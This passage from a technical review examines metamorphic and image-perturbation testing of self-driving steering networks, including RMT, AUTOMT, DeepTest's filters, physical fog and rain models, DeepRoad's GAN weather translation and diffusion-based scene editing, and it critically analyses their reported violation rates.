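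Some researchers judge the whole path so that they don't have to name a single correct angle. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a tool that does this, Decictor, which makes small changes to a simulated scene that don't alter the best path. A drive that departs from that path is then a violation.

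### Relations that expect a change

Good driving often means responding to changes in the scene, and a relation that requires the steering angle to stay the same cannot test for that. Deng and colleagues built a tool, RMT, in which testers write relations as if-then sentences. One of their examples requires the car to slow down by at least 30 per cent if a pedestrian appears at the roadside.

RMT analyses the grammar of the sentence and matches its nouns by meaning to a fixed list of things found on roads, so "person" matches "pedestrian". RMT then reduces the verb in the first half to adding, removing or replacing something, which determines the edit the image software makes. It turns the second half into an inequality. If $x_1$ is the network's speed on the seed image and $x_2$ its speed on the altered one, "slow down" becomes $x_1>x_2$, and "slow down at least 30%" becomes $(x_1-x_2)/x_1\ge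 0.3$.

Deng and colleagues trained Epoch and adapted versions of two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet101, to predict either speed or steering angle on A2D2, a German driving dataset. They made 3,846 test cases from 942 test images and seven rules. The percentages below are the shares of cases that violated each rule.

| Change to the scene | Expected response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
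| Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down | 55.3% | 8.7% | 12.8% |
| Speed-limit sign at the roadside | Slow down | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down by at least 30% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Pedestrian appears, then comes closer | Slow down, then slow down more | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
| No lane lines | Same angle | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Trees in place of buildings | Same angle | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
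| Night | Slow down | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |

The three steering networks had almost the same mean absolute error, between 2.65 and 2.73 degrees, but replacing buildings with trees disturbed VGG16 on 42 per cent of images and ResNet101 on none. VGG16 had evidently learned to use the buildings, which could not be seen from its average error.

For speed, the result depends mostly on how large a reduction the tester requires. The first and third rows use the same 532 images, but requiring a 30 per cent reduction instead of any reduction raises VGG16's violation rate from 9 to 96 per cent. Requiring a 10 per cent reduction raises it to 89 per cent. VGG16 and ResNet101 therefore usually slowed down for a pedestrian, but only very slightly, while Epoch failed to slow down in more than half of the cases. Whether that is a fault depends on the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian, which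 the rule does not include.

The plain "slow down" rule has the opposite weakness, since even the smallest decrease satisfies it. A network that did not respond to pedestrians, but whose speed shifted slightly up or down whenever the picture changed, would pass about half the time, which is close to Epoch's 55 per cent. Requiring a further decrease when the pedestrian is brought closer makes passing by chance less likely, and all three networks did worse on that rule.

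Deng and colleagues also asked drivers on a crowdsourcing site to rate VGG16's responses to 345 pairs of images from 1 (unreasonable) to 7 (reasonable). For most of the rules, drivers gave the violating responses a median of 6, and across the whole sample the violations scored higher on average than responses that obeyed the rules. These ratings do not support the paper's conclusion that the violations are probably real errors. The study can't show that the rules are wrong either, because the sample contained few violations for most of them.

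### Relations that language models derive from traffic law

A tester who writes metamorphic relations by hand can cover only the situations they think of. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the relations from 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. Each relation has the form *given* a type of road, *when* something in the scene changes, *then* the car should respond in a stated way. Three language models each propose a version, and a checking step picks the one most consistent with the original rule. Another model describes the scene in a recorded drive so that the tool can find a relation that fits it. Image and video generators then produce the altered drive.

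Three specialists in metamorphic testing reviewed the relations, and in over 93 per cent of their ratings they agreed that the relation matched the traffic rule. One objection was that a relation had the car slow down at a 50 km/h sign, which is wrong if the car is already below 50. Another was that a relation had the car keep its current speed at a green light, so a stationary car would not start moving. Liang and colleagues answer that the tool takes the car's speed into account when it picks a relation for a drive.

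Producing the altered drives was harder than producing the relations. Only 41 per cent of the German test cases and 48 per cent of the Californian ones passed the tool's automatic validity checks. Those that failed usually did so because the requested change did not show properly in the picture. With nine relations handwritten by experts, the pass rates were 50 per cent for the German cases and 39 per cent for the Californian ones. The gain was in variety, as the valid cases covered 46 kinds of change, compared with nine for the experts' relations.

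Liang and colleagues tested six networks, and the derived relations produced more violations than the handwritten ones on every network in both regions. On German roads, VGG16's violation rate was 28 per cent with the derived relations and 16 per cent with the handwritten ones. But they set the tolerance from the spread of predictions across all six networks, so replacing one network could change the number of violations counted for the other five.

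They also asked 15 licensed drivers to judge 118 of the test cases, which shows better than DeepTest's own check how often a violation means bad driving. The drivers' judgements matched the relations in 66 per cent of cases. Chance alone would give about 50 per cent, given how often the drivers objected and the relations were violated. The drivers considered about a third of the violations reasonable driving, compared with the 2 per cent that DeepTest dismissed. The relations also missed about 40 per cent of the responses that the drivers thought unreasonable. The drivers agreed only modestly among themselves, so part of the mismatch reflects differences of opinion about good driving.

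Language models can also produce different relations from the same prompt on different days. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) applies a similar method to simulation models of machines. It separates writing relations from refining them to make the results more repeatable, but reports that full repeatability remains difficult. A tester who wants to compare two versions of a network should therefore save the relations and use the same set for both.

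Two of the disputed cases in the drivers' study show how much a test's result depends on the wording of the relation. In one, the tool added snow and the network kept its speed. The relation required it to slow down, but the drivers thought the conditions were good enough to keep going at that speed. In the other, the tool added a red light and the network slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop.

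## Imitating weather, light and camera faults with image filters

Whether a car should slow down for added snow depends on how much snow the software draws in the picture. DeepTest drew its weather with image filters, which calculate each new pixel from the old ones by a fixed rule. Filters need little computation and no training data, but a network may fail because of something in the filtered picture that no real road or camera would produce.

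### DeepTest's seven simple filters

Tian and colleagues built seven of DeepTest's nine filters with OpenCV, a free image-processing library, and made the other two, rain and fog, in Adobe Photoshop.

Like DeepXplore's lighting change, the brightness filter adds a constant $b$ to every pixel value $p$. The contrast filter multiplies every value by a constant $a$:

$$p'=p+b\qquad\qquad p'=a\,p$$

DeepTest uses values of $b$ from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and values of $a$ from 1.2 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. Pixel values above 255 (white) are normally capped at 255. Suppose a kerb in shadow has a value of 40, the asphalt 90 and the lane line 180.

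| Setting | Kerb | Asphalt | Lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed image | 40 | 90 | 180 |
| Brightness, $b$ = 100 | 140 | 190 | 255 |
| Contrast, $a$ = 1.2 | 48 | 108 | 216 |
| Contrast, $a$ = 3.0 | 120 | 255 | 255 |

At the strongest contrast setting, every pixel with a value above 85 turns white and the lane line disappears into the road. A wrong angle on that image is weak evidence of a fault in the network. The ranges also leave out common conditions such as dusk and haze, since no setting darkens the image or reduces its contrast.

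Four of the filters move pixels without changing their values. They are affine maps, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Each one multiplies a pixel's coordinates by a matrix $M$:

$$\begin{bmatrix}x'\\y'\end{bmatrix}=M\begin{bmatrix}x\\y\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

The last column of the table shows where the mildest setting moves a pixel at (200, 100).

| Filter | $M$ | Settings | New position |
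|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $\begin{bmatrix}1&0&t_x\\0&1&t_y\end{bmatrix}$ | 10 to 100 pixels along both axes | (210, 110) |
| Scaling | $\begin{bmatrix}s_x&0&0\\0&s_y&0\end{bmatrix}$ | 1.5 to 6 times | (300, 150) |
| Shear | $\begin{bmatrix}1&k&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}$ | $k$ from −1.0 to −0.1 | (190, 100) |
| Rotation | $\begin{bmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi&0\\\sin\varphi&\cos\varphi&0\end{bmatrix}$ | $\varphi$ from 3 to 30 degrees | (194, 110) |

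The ends of these ranges are extreme. A shear of −1 makes vertical lines lean at 45 degrees. Enlarging an image by a factor of six in width and height, then cropping it to its original size, leaves one thirty-sixth of the scene. DeepTest's limit on the average error probably excluded many of these extreme settings from its count of violations.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a value calculated from its neighbours. An averaging blur is a convolution, the same sliding weighted sum that a network's convolutional layers use. With a 3 × 3 grid, each of the nine pixels has a weight of 1/9. If a lane line is one pixel wide and has a value of 180 on asphalt with a value of 90, this blur turns it into a band three pixels wide with a value of 120. With DeepTest's largest grid, 6 × 6, the band has a value of 105 and is barely lighter than the road. Gaussian blur works similarly but gives nearer pixels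 more weight.

Tian and colleagues also class their median and bilateral filters as convolutions, although strictly they are not. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which erases a one-pixel line. A bilateral filter averages mainly pixels of similar brightness, which keeps the line's edges sharp. DeepTest counts violations for all four filters together under "blur", so the counts don't show whether a network failed because the filter had erased the lane lines.

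Tian and colleagues layered several Photoshop filters to imitate rain and fog, citing tutorials for photographers. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, object that this takes too much manual work for large-scale testing. DeepTest also lists no range of strengths for either effect, so its results don't show how a network's error grows as the weather worsens. In *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024), the error of PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, was more than twice as large in heavy rain as in light rain.

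### Fog and distance

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to clear photographs of city streets with the standard formula for daytime fog:

$$I=R\,t+L\,(1-t)\qquad\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $R$ is the pixel in clear weather, $I$ is the same pixel in fog and $L$ is the brightness of the fog. The share of the scene's light that reaches the camera is $t$, which falls with the distance $d$ in metres. A larger $\beta$ means thicker fog. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ drops to 5 per cent, or 2.996/$\beta$ metres. By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than a kilometre, so $\beta$ is at least about 0.003.

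This example uses fog with a visibility of 150 metres, for which $\beta$ is about 0.02. In clear weather, the lane line is 90 units brighter than the asphalt, and fog multiplies that difference by $t$. The last column shows a filter that ignores distance and halves the contrast everywhere.

| Distance | Light that gets through | Difference in real fog | Difference with an even filter |
|---|---|---|---|
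| 10 m | 82% | 74 | 45 |
| 50 m | 37% | 33 | 45 |
| 100 m | 14% | 12 | 45 |

A filter that adds fog evenly across the image makes nearby lane lines fainter and distant ones clearer than they would be in real fog. Nearby lines show where the car is in its lane, and distant ones show the next bend. A network that relies on nearby lines might therefore cope with real fog but fail the filtered test, while one that relies on distant lines might pass the test but fail in real fog.

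Fog in *CD-COCO* (2023), a collection of deliberately distorted photographs, also thickens with distance, because its designers found that evenly spread fog looked unrealistic. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the "fog" filters of robustness benchmarks, which are designed to stress networks, from physical models based on depth and lighting.

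The physical formula requires the distance to the scene at every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated it from pairs of images taken side by side, then had to repair large holes and errors in the estimates. The formula also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and equally bright across the scene. The second assumption generally holds only by day, so the formula is unsuitable for headlights in fog at night.

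### Rain on the lens

Zhang and colleagues built DeepRoad partly because they found DeepTest's weather effects unconvincing. They thought its fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain like a group of lines drawn over the scene. They argue that in real rain the camera is usually wet and the picture blurred. A failure on DeepTest's images may therefore result from the unrealistic images rather than a defect in the network.

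Rambo, which had most of DeepTest's fog violations, compares consecutive frames by subtracting one from the next. This largely cancels out fog that stays in exactly the same place, but any change in the fog between frames looks like movement. Some of Rambo's failures could therefore come from how the fog was drawn.

Research on the physics of rain supports the objection. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculated that in rain of 50 millimetres an hour, only 1.24 per cent of the drops cover a whole pixel or more. The rest merge into a haze, though a less conspicuous one than the streaks. For a rainfall rate $r$ in millimetres an hour and a distance $d$ in kilometres, the share of light that gets through is

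$$t=e^{-0.312\,r^{0.67}d}$$

When rain falls at 50 millimetres an hour, about 65 per cent of the light from an object 100 metres away reaches the camera, as in a light fog with a visibility of 700 metres. Tremblay and colleagues add the larger drops as individual streaks whose brightness depends on the surrounding scene.

They also examined real rain photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset. The pictures are dark, with heavy cloud and out-of-focus drops on the lens, but they don't show the falling rain that DeepTest imitates with lines.

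Realistic-looking rain isn't necessarily accurate, however. When 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked in 42 images, real photographs scored 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, images from a generative network scored 0.68, and images from the physical model scored 0.44. The generative network's images had the wet, gloomy look that the physical model's lacked, but they sometimes showed reflections of objects that weren't there. With the physical model, a tester can also set the rainfall rate. *GSRAIN* (2026) takes this further by adding calibrated rain to 3D reconstructions of real streets and letting UniAD, a system that plans a path from camera images, drive through them at three rainfall intensities.

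Filters can also imitate a wet lens. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a testing library in which drops stick to the simulated lens, slide down and merge over many frames. When the network is driving, a drop that stays in place may push the steering the same way for several seconds.

### A benchmark of 32 filters

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) based a much larger comparison, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, on an earlier version of the same library. They searched the literature for ways of altering images and found 2,943 papers. They read these in order of citations and date until ten in a row added nothing new, which gave them 38 types of alteration, from camera noise to dotted lines drawn across the road.

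They rejected five types as invalid. Rotation, shear and reflection can distort a scene so badly that even a person could not choose a steering command. Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture, exaggerated textures and colours. CycleGAN, a generative method, works only on images similar to those it was trained on. They also dropped zoom blur, leaving 32 types, because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame and a simulator running at 30 frames per second allows only 33.3.

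DeepTest had used two of the rejected types, rotation and shear. The argument against rotation is about large angles, such as turning the picture upside down, and doesn't apply to DeepTest's mildest setting of 3 degrees, so limiting the angle would have been enough.

Lambertenghi and colleagues set the strength of each filter by eye. They increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. Leonhard and colleagues add that three people did this independently, judging whether a person could still confidently choose a driving action.

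This method has an advantage over DeepTest's fixed ranges because each failure occurs on a picture that people judged good enough to drive by. But level 3 fog does not correspond to a particular visibility in metres, and it is not physically equivalent to level 3 snow. If the assessors had tolerated slightly heavier snow, the snow filter would probably have caused more failures.

For the driving tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues used a version of DAVE-2 that controls speed as well as steering. They trained it separately for two simulators, one from Udacity and one that reproduces Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. Without filters, the networks completed all ten test roads in both simulators. The researchers tested each filter at five strengths on every road, which made 50 runs per filter in each simulator. A run failed if the car left its lane or had not finished after 200 seconds.

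| Filter | Success, Udacity | Off road / too slow | Success, Donkey Car | Off road / too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 35 / 0 | 96% | 2 / 0 |
| Fog | 54% | 23 / 0 | 90% | 5 / 0 |
| Brightness | 92% | 3 / 1 | 96% | 2 / 0 |
| Contrast | 90% | 4 / 1 | 52% | 17 / 7 |
| False colour | 24% | 38 / 0 | 82% | 5 / 4 |
| Translation | 20% | 29 / 11 | 64% | 18 / 0 |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 11 / 5 | 46% | 0 / 27 |
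| Zigzag lines | 100% | 0 / 0 | 100% | 0 / 0 |

Some of these failures have little to do with steering. In Donkey Car, increasing the colour saturation never sent the car off the road, but in 27 of the 50 runs the car was too slow to finish. A tester interested in steering should count only the runs in which the car left the lane.

### Can filters be ranked by how dangerous they are?

Snow was among the most harmful filters in Udacity and among the least harmful in Donkey Car, while the reverse was true of contrast. The correlation between the two simulators' success rates is only about 0.35 across all 33 sets of results (the benchmark lists increased and decreased saturation separately). Zigzag lines, elastic distortion and some kinds of noise did little harm in either simulator. The results are much less consistent for the filters that caused many failures, which are the ones testers most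 want to rank.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the cars' physics. Udacity simulates friction at the wheels, whereas Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly according to the commands. That may explain why Udacity had more failures overall, but it doesn't easily explain why contrast was so much more harmful in Donkey Car. The two networks also learned from different images, so each may rely on different features of the road. To separate these causes, a tester could train several networks for the same simulator. If the rankings differed as much between those networks as they do between the two simulators, the car's physics could not be the main reason.

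Results from other systems are also mixed on whether snow or fog does more damage. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), snow did more damage on average than fog or brightness changes, as it did in Udacity. But when Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, the snow filter reduced its score from 0.66 to 0.64, while fog reduced it to 0.56.

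The order can also change within one simulator. Udacity can render weather as part of the 3D scene, without a filter. DAVE-2 completed 64 per cent of another set of roads in clear weather, 42 per cent in rain, 35 per cent in snow and 14 per cent in fog. It did worse in rendered fog than in rendered snow, the reverse of the result with filters. The comparison is rough because the network had new training data and the set of roads was small. The paper gives 15 roads, but the percentages fit 14.

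Leonhard and colleagues nevertheless built a single ranking from 2,450 scenarios in the two simulators. Their search software needs to represent the type of filter as a number so that it can move from one filter to a slightly more harmful one. An inaccurate ranking makes this search less efficient but doesn't invalidate the failures it finds. However, such a ranking is unreliable as a general guide to which conditions are dangerous, so testers should measure the order again for each network.

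### Filters compared with real weather

The most direct check on a fog filter would be to record the same road in clear weather and in fog, add filtered fog to the clear recording, and compare the network's steering angles on the two foggy versions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), for networks that label each pixel as road, car or another class. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street photographs, and tested them on filtered Cityscapes images and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. The 15 filters, each with five levels of severity, belong to a family introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018).

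For snow, the networks' scores on filtered and real images had a correlation of 0.867, even though the filtered images don't look like real snow to a person. For fog, the correlation was only 0.349. A frost filter, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost, predicted scores in real fog better than the fog filter did, with a correlation of 0.680. Scores with the brightness filter had a correlation of only 0.270 with scores at night. Scores averaged over all 15 filters had a correlation of 0.759 with scores in real conditions.

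These figures show whether the same networks do well on both kinds of image, but not whether filtered and real weather reduce their scores by the same amount. Some correlation is expected because better networks tend to do better on everything, which makes the low figure for fog more informative. Agnihotri and colleagues did not test steering networks or DeepTest's Photoshop effects. Still, most of DeepTest's violations come from fog, and Agnihotri and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that a network that fails in filtered fog would also fail in real fog.

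Recordings of steering in real bad weather exist. *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (2020) reports a root-mean-square error of 7.18 degrees of steering-wheel angle for a camera-only network on four drives in different road and weather conditions. Such an error cannot validate a filter by itself, because the roads differ as well as the weather. To validate a filter, a tester would need recordings of the same bends in clear and bad weather, with the car in nearly the same position in both.

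## Changing the scene with GANs and diffusion models

Recordings of the same bends in both good and bad weather are scarce, but generative models can learn from unmatched recordings. DeepRoad used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Later tools use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step and can follow a written instruction such as "change season to autumn". Both kinds of model can cover a road and its trees in snow, which a simple filter cannot do. But they can also shift the road's position in the image, making the original steering angle incorrect.

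### Learning snow without matched pictures

Zhang and colleagues built DeepRoad around UNIT, a model that Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) introduced in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*. When collections of sunny and snowy pictures are unmatched, infinitely many ways of pairing the pictures fit the data. A model could turn every left bend in sunshine into a right bend in snow and still produce convincing snow. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that a sunny picture and its snowy counterpart share the same latent code, a list of numbers that describes the scene but not the weather.

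UNIT consists of six networks, three for each kind of weather. With sunshine as 1 and snow as 2, the encoders $E_1$ and $E_2$ turn a picture into a code, and the generators $G_1$ and $G_2$ turn a code into a sunny or a snowy picture. The discriminators $D_1$ and $D_2$ estimate the probability that a sunny or a snowy picture is real. To add snow to a sunny image $x_1$, the software encodes it as sunny and decodes it as snowy:

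$$x_{1\to2}=G_2(E_1(x_1))$$

This works only if a code represents the same content for both generators. To encourage that, the two encoders share the weights of their last layer, and the two generators share the weights of their first.

Three losses guide the training. The VAE loss, named after the variational autoencoder, makes each encoder and generator reproduce their own kind of picture. Apart from constants, the sunny version is

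$$L_{VAE_1}=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_1(z\,|\,x_1)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)+\lambda_2\,|x_1-G_1(z)|$$

The encoder produces a distribution of possible codes, $q_1$, and the software samples the code $z$ from it. The KL term measures how far $q_1$ is from a standard normal distribution, which keeps the sunny and snowy codes in the same range of values. The second term is the difference between the original picture and the copy.

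The GAN loss makes the snow look real. Averaged over many pictures, it is

$$L_{GAN_2}=\lambda_0\big[\log D_2(x_2)+\log(1-D_2(G_2(z_1)))\big]$$

where $x_2$ is a real snowy picture and $z_1$ is the code of a sunny one. The discriminator tries to raise this value and the generator tries to lower it. If the discriminator gives real snow a probability of 0.9 and generated snow 0.1, the bracket is −0.21. If it can no longer tell them apart and gives both 0.5, the bracket falls to −1.39.

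The cycle-consistency loss translates a picture into snow and back again, then penalises any difference from the original:

$$L_{CC_1}=\lambda_4\,|x_1-G_1(E_2(G_2(E_1(x_1))))|+\text{KL terms}$$

Training uses a weighted sum of all three losses for both directions. Liu and colleagues set the weights to 100 for the picture differences, 10 for the GAN loss and 0.1 for the KL terms.

They measured accuracy on a task with known answers, turning satellite photographs into maps. The full model coloured 60.0 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 56.9 per cent without the shared weights and 56.8 per cent without the cycle loss. Both constraints improved accuracy, but the full model still coloured 40 per cent of pixels incorrectly.

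None of the three losses refers to steering or requires the road to stay in place. If the snowy generator moved every road slightly to the left and the sunny generator moved it back, the cycle loss would be zero. The shared weights make this less likely but don't rule it out, so someone still has to check the road's position in the generated pictures.

### Two YouTube videos

Zhang and colleagues trained UNIT on sunny frames from the Udacity drives, 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 frames of hard rain. The snow comes from a 29-minute YouTube video of a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, at 7 a.m. in January. The rain comes from a 69-minute video titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr". They skipped near-identical frames and manually removed frames that showed the wipers moving. Liu and colleagues had used 6,044 snowy and 28,915 rainy images from drives on different days in different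 cities.

A model trained on a single video for each kind of weather cannot separate the weather from the camera, the place or the time of day. Zhang and colleagues present one generated picture, with snow, a relatively dark sky and light in front of the car, as a success. The darkness may come from the early hour of the recording instead of the snow, so a steering network that fails on such a picture may be failing because of the dark.

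DeepRoad's images look much more like photographs than DeepTest's, but Zhang and colleagues only show samples and did not ask anyone to rate them. They acknowledge that trees or cars may be missing from the generated version of a scene. A missing car could affect steering, though a missing tree should not.

The table gives the number of violations DeepRoad found at four bounds on the change in angle.

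| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

If these are degrees of the steering wheel, as Deng and colleagues take them to be, 40 degrees turns the road wheels by only about 3 degrees at the steering ratio they use, 14.4 to 1. The share of images that failed is also unclear. The 5,279 failures would be 25 per cent of the 20,826 frames in the two Udacity test recordings together, but 94 per cent of the frames in the shorter recording alone.

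### Autumn in the rain

Autumn's count in rain is the same at every bound, so each altered image changed its steering angle by either less than 10 degrees or more than 40. By contrast, raising the bound from 10 to 40 degrees removes 90 per cent of Chauffeur's rain violations and all of Rwightman's. A network that steers less accurately as the view gets worse should make errors of all sizes, so Autumn's pattern looks more like the result of a broken input or a software error.

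Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it is only a convolutional network and does not use earlier frames. But according to Oinar and Kim, the optical flow that Autumn's convolutional network receives is a weighted average over several earlier frames. Autumn therefore does use earlier frames, and the motion between them is its only input for steering.

DeepRoad, however, alters each frame separately. UNIT, in Liu and colleagues' formula, adds fresh random noise to the code, so it could translate the same frame slightly differently each time. Generated streaks and reflections need not move with the road between frames. The Udacity frames are only a twentieth of a second apart, so the real motion between them is small. The optical-flow software could mistake the generated changes for movement, and Autumn would then steer by motion that a camera would not record in real rain.

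This explanation is an inference from how the two systems work, and Zhang and colleagues show no flow images that could confirm it. It fits Autumn's accuracy on unaltered frames, for which *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports an RMSE of 0.049 on the Udacity test set, or about 1.2 degrees on the 25-degree scale. But averaging the flow should cancel some of the random flicker, and flicker alone doesn't explain why other rainy images hardly affected the angle.

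A tester could check this with UNIT itself by passing the sunny frames through the sunny encoder and the *sunny* generator, which redraws every frame without changing the weather. If Autumn's steering angles still jumped, the cause would be the redrawing and not the rain.

Until someone runs that check, we can conclude little about bad weather from Autumn's results, which make up 72 per cent of DeepRoad's violations at the 10-degree bound. The results for the other two networks are more credible. In snow, Chauffeur had 4,839 violations and Rwightman had 334, but the two had almost the same number in rain.

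### An input check that rejects the test weather

The version of the DeepRoad paper that Zhang and colleagues presented at the ASE conference in 2018 adds a second tool, which checks whether a camera image is similar enough to the training data for the steering network to handle. The tool passes the image through VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, and records features of the image's content and texture. It then uses principal component analysis to compress these features into three numbers, the coordinates of a point. It averages the distances from this point to those of the nearest 100 of 600 sampled training images and rejects the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

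When tested on real images with a threshold of 2.5, the tool rejected all of the rainy ones, 85 per cent of the snowy ones and 21 per cent of the sunny ones. It is meant to signal when a driver should take over, and Zhang and colleagues did not use it to remove bad images from their own tests.

The two halves of DeepRoad are hard to reconcile, because the metamorphic test counts a changed steering angle in rain as a fault, while the input check treats rain as something the network should never have to handle. A tester needs to decide first which conditions the network is meant for. Rejecting a fifth of ordinary sunny frames would also make the warning useless. Since the rainy and snowy images came from YouTube, the check may be detecting a different camera as much as different weather. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which used the check as a baseline for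 another detector, reports that it needs a great deal of computation and memory.

### Diffusion models inside a simulator

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the use of generated scenery to closed-loop testing. The software redraws each camera image from a driving simulator and passes the result to the steering network. The simulator then moves the car according to the network's command. The network receives images of a desert or a dust storm, while the car still drives on the simulator's original road.

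They compared three ways of redrawing the image:

- **Instruction editing** gives the whole image and a written instruction to a model called InstructPix2Pix. One setting controls how closely the result follows the instruction, and another controls how much of the original it keeps. If the first is too strong, the road can change shape.
- **Inpainting** keeps the road pixels exactly as they were and has Stable Diffusion paint everything else from a written description. The simulator knows which pixels belong to the road, so the mask is exact.
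- **Inpainting with refinement** adds noise to the inpainted picture and removes it again with ControlNet, which follows an outline of the edges in the original image. This blends the road into its new surroundings, but it can also alter the road.

A separate network then marks the road in the original and new images. The software scores the similarity of the two road shapes from 0 to 1 and discards the new image if the score is below 0.9. Baresi and colleagues chose this threshold using 150 simulator images of straight roads, left bends and right bends, so that images from different groups would not count as the same road.

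About 52 per cent of the images from instruction editing passed, compared with 88 per cent from refinement and over 99 per cent from inpainting. Inpainting was almost certain to have a high pass rate because it copies the road.

To check the validator, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

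| | People judged the road the same | People judged it different |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Software rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report the three wrong acceptances as 3 per cent of all 87 pairs. A tester will probably care more about the error rate among accepted images, since only those reach the steering network. That rate is 6 per cent (3 of 51). The 16 wrong rejections only waste computing time. Neither the software nor the participants had to check whether a bend had become slightly tighter, which could change the correct steering angle by a few degrees.

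### Keeping one frame consistent with the next

Diffusion models were too slow for this kind of test, taking 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image. Consecutive frames could also look drastically different, which would give a network that uses several frames the same problem suspected in Autumn's case.

Baresi and colleagues dealt with both problems by distillation, which trains a small, fast network to imitate a large one. For each condition and each method, they trained a CycleGAN on 2,000 pairs of simulator and diffusion images. Each CycleGAN generates an image in 12 milliseconds. Using one lengthened a 15.7-minute test run by less than 2 per cent, while running the diffusion models directly stretched it to between 53 and 77 minutes.

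Each CycleGAN learns a single style, such as "desert", so consecutive frames should look alike. The study didn't measure this directly, but flicker would probably make a network steer jerkily, and the three convolutional networks mostly steered more smoothly than usual on the generated images. The fourth, a vision transformer, which relates every part of the image to every other part, mostly steered more abruptly. Unlike Autumn, none of the four uses optical flow, so the study doesn't show whether distillation would have solved Autumn's problem.

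### Why the least realistic pictures caused the most failures

For the driving tests, Baresi and colleagues chose nine of 52 possible conditions. They excluded rain and snow because a slippery road might require different steering, but kept "winter". Each of four networks drove through all nine conditions as made by each of three methods, for a total of 108 runs. The cars left the lane or hit something 600 times.

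| Network | Instruction editing | Inpainting | With refinement | Simulator's own conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 107 | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Chauffeur | 104 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Epoch | 151 | 41 | 28 | 5 |
| Vision transformer | 49 | 33 | 46 | 8 |
| **Total** | **411** | **97** | **92** | **31** |

Baresi and colleagues report 600 failures, 20 times as many as in the simulator's own conditions. This ratio compares total failures, and the simulator offers only a few times of day and kinds of weather, so part of the difference comes from testing more conditions.

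Instruction editing caused over two-thirds of the failures. People who rated the realism of the pictures from 1 to 5 scored it lowest and inpainting with refinement highest, and the latter also caused the fewest failures. A tester who picked the method with the most failures would therefore get the failures that are hardest to trust.

The cause may be unfamiliarity rather than realism. Baresi and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar each set of pictures was. They trained a network to compress and rebuild the steering networks' training images, then recorded its error on the new ones. For dust storm, forest and night, the three least familiar conditions, the error was 0.218 with instruction editing and about 0.08 with the other two methods. Those conditions account for 252 of instruction editing's 411 failures.

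In sunny, summer and afternoon scenes, instruction editing had an error of only 0.074, within the range for refinement. It caused 35 failures in these scenes, while refinement caused 20 to 50 in each group of three conditions. The two methods therefore found about the same number of failures at a similar level of unfamiliarity.

The extra failures may still matter, because a real dust storm would also be unfamiliar to these networks, and they might well fail in it. A tester would need realistic pictures of storms that are just as far from the training data to find out whether the networks failed because the storm was unfamiliar or because the software drew it badly.

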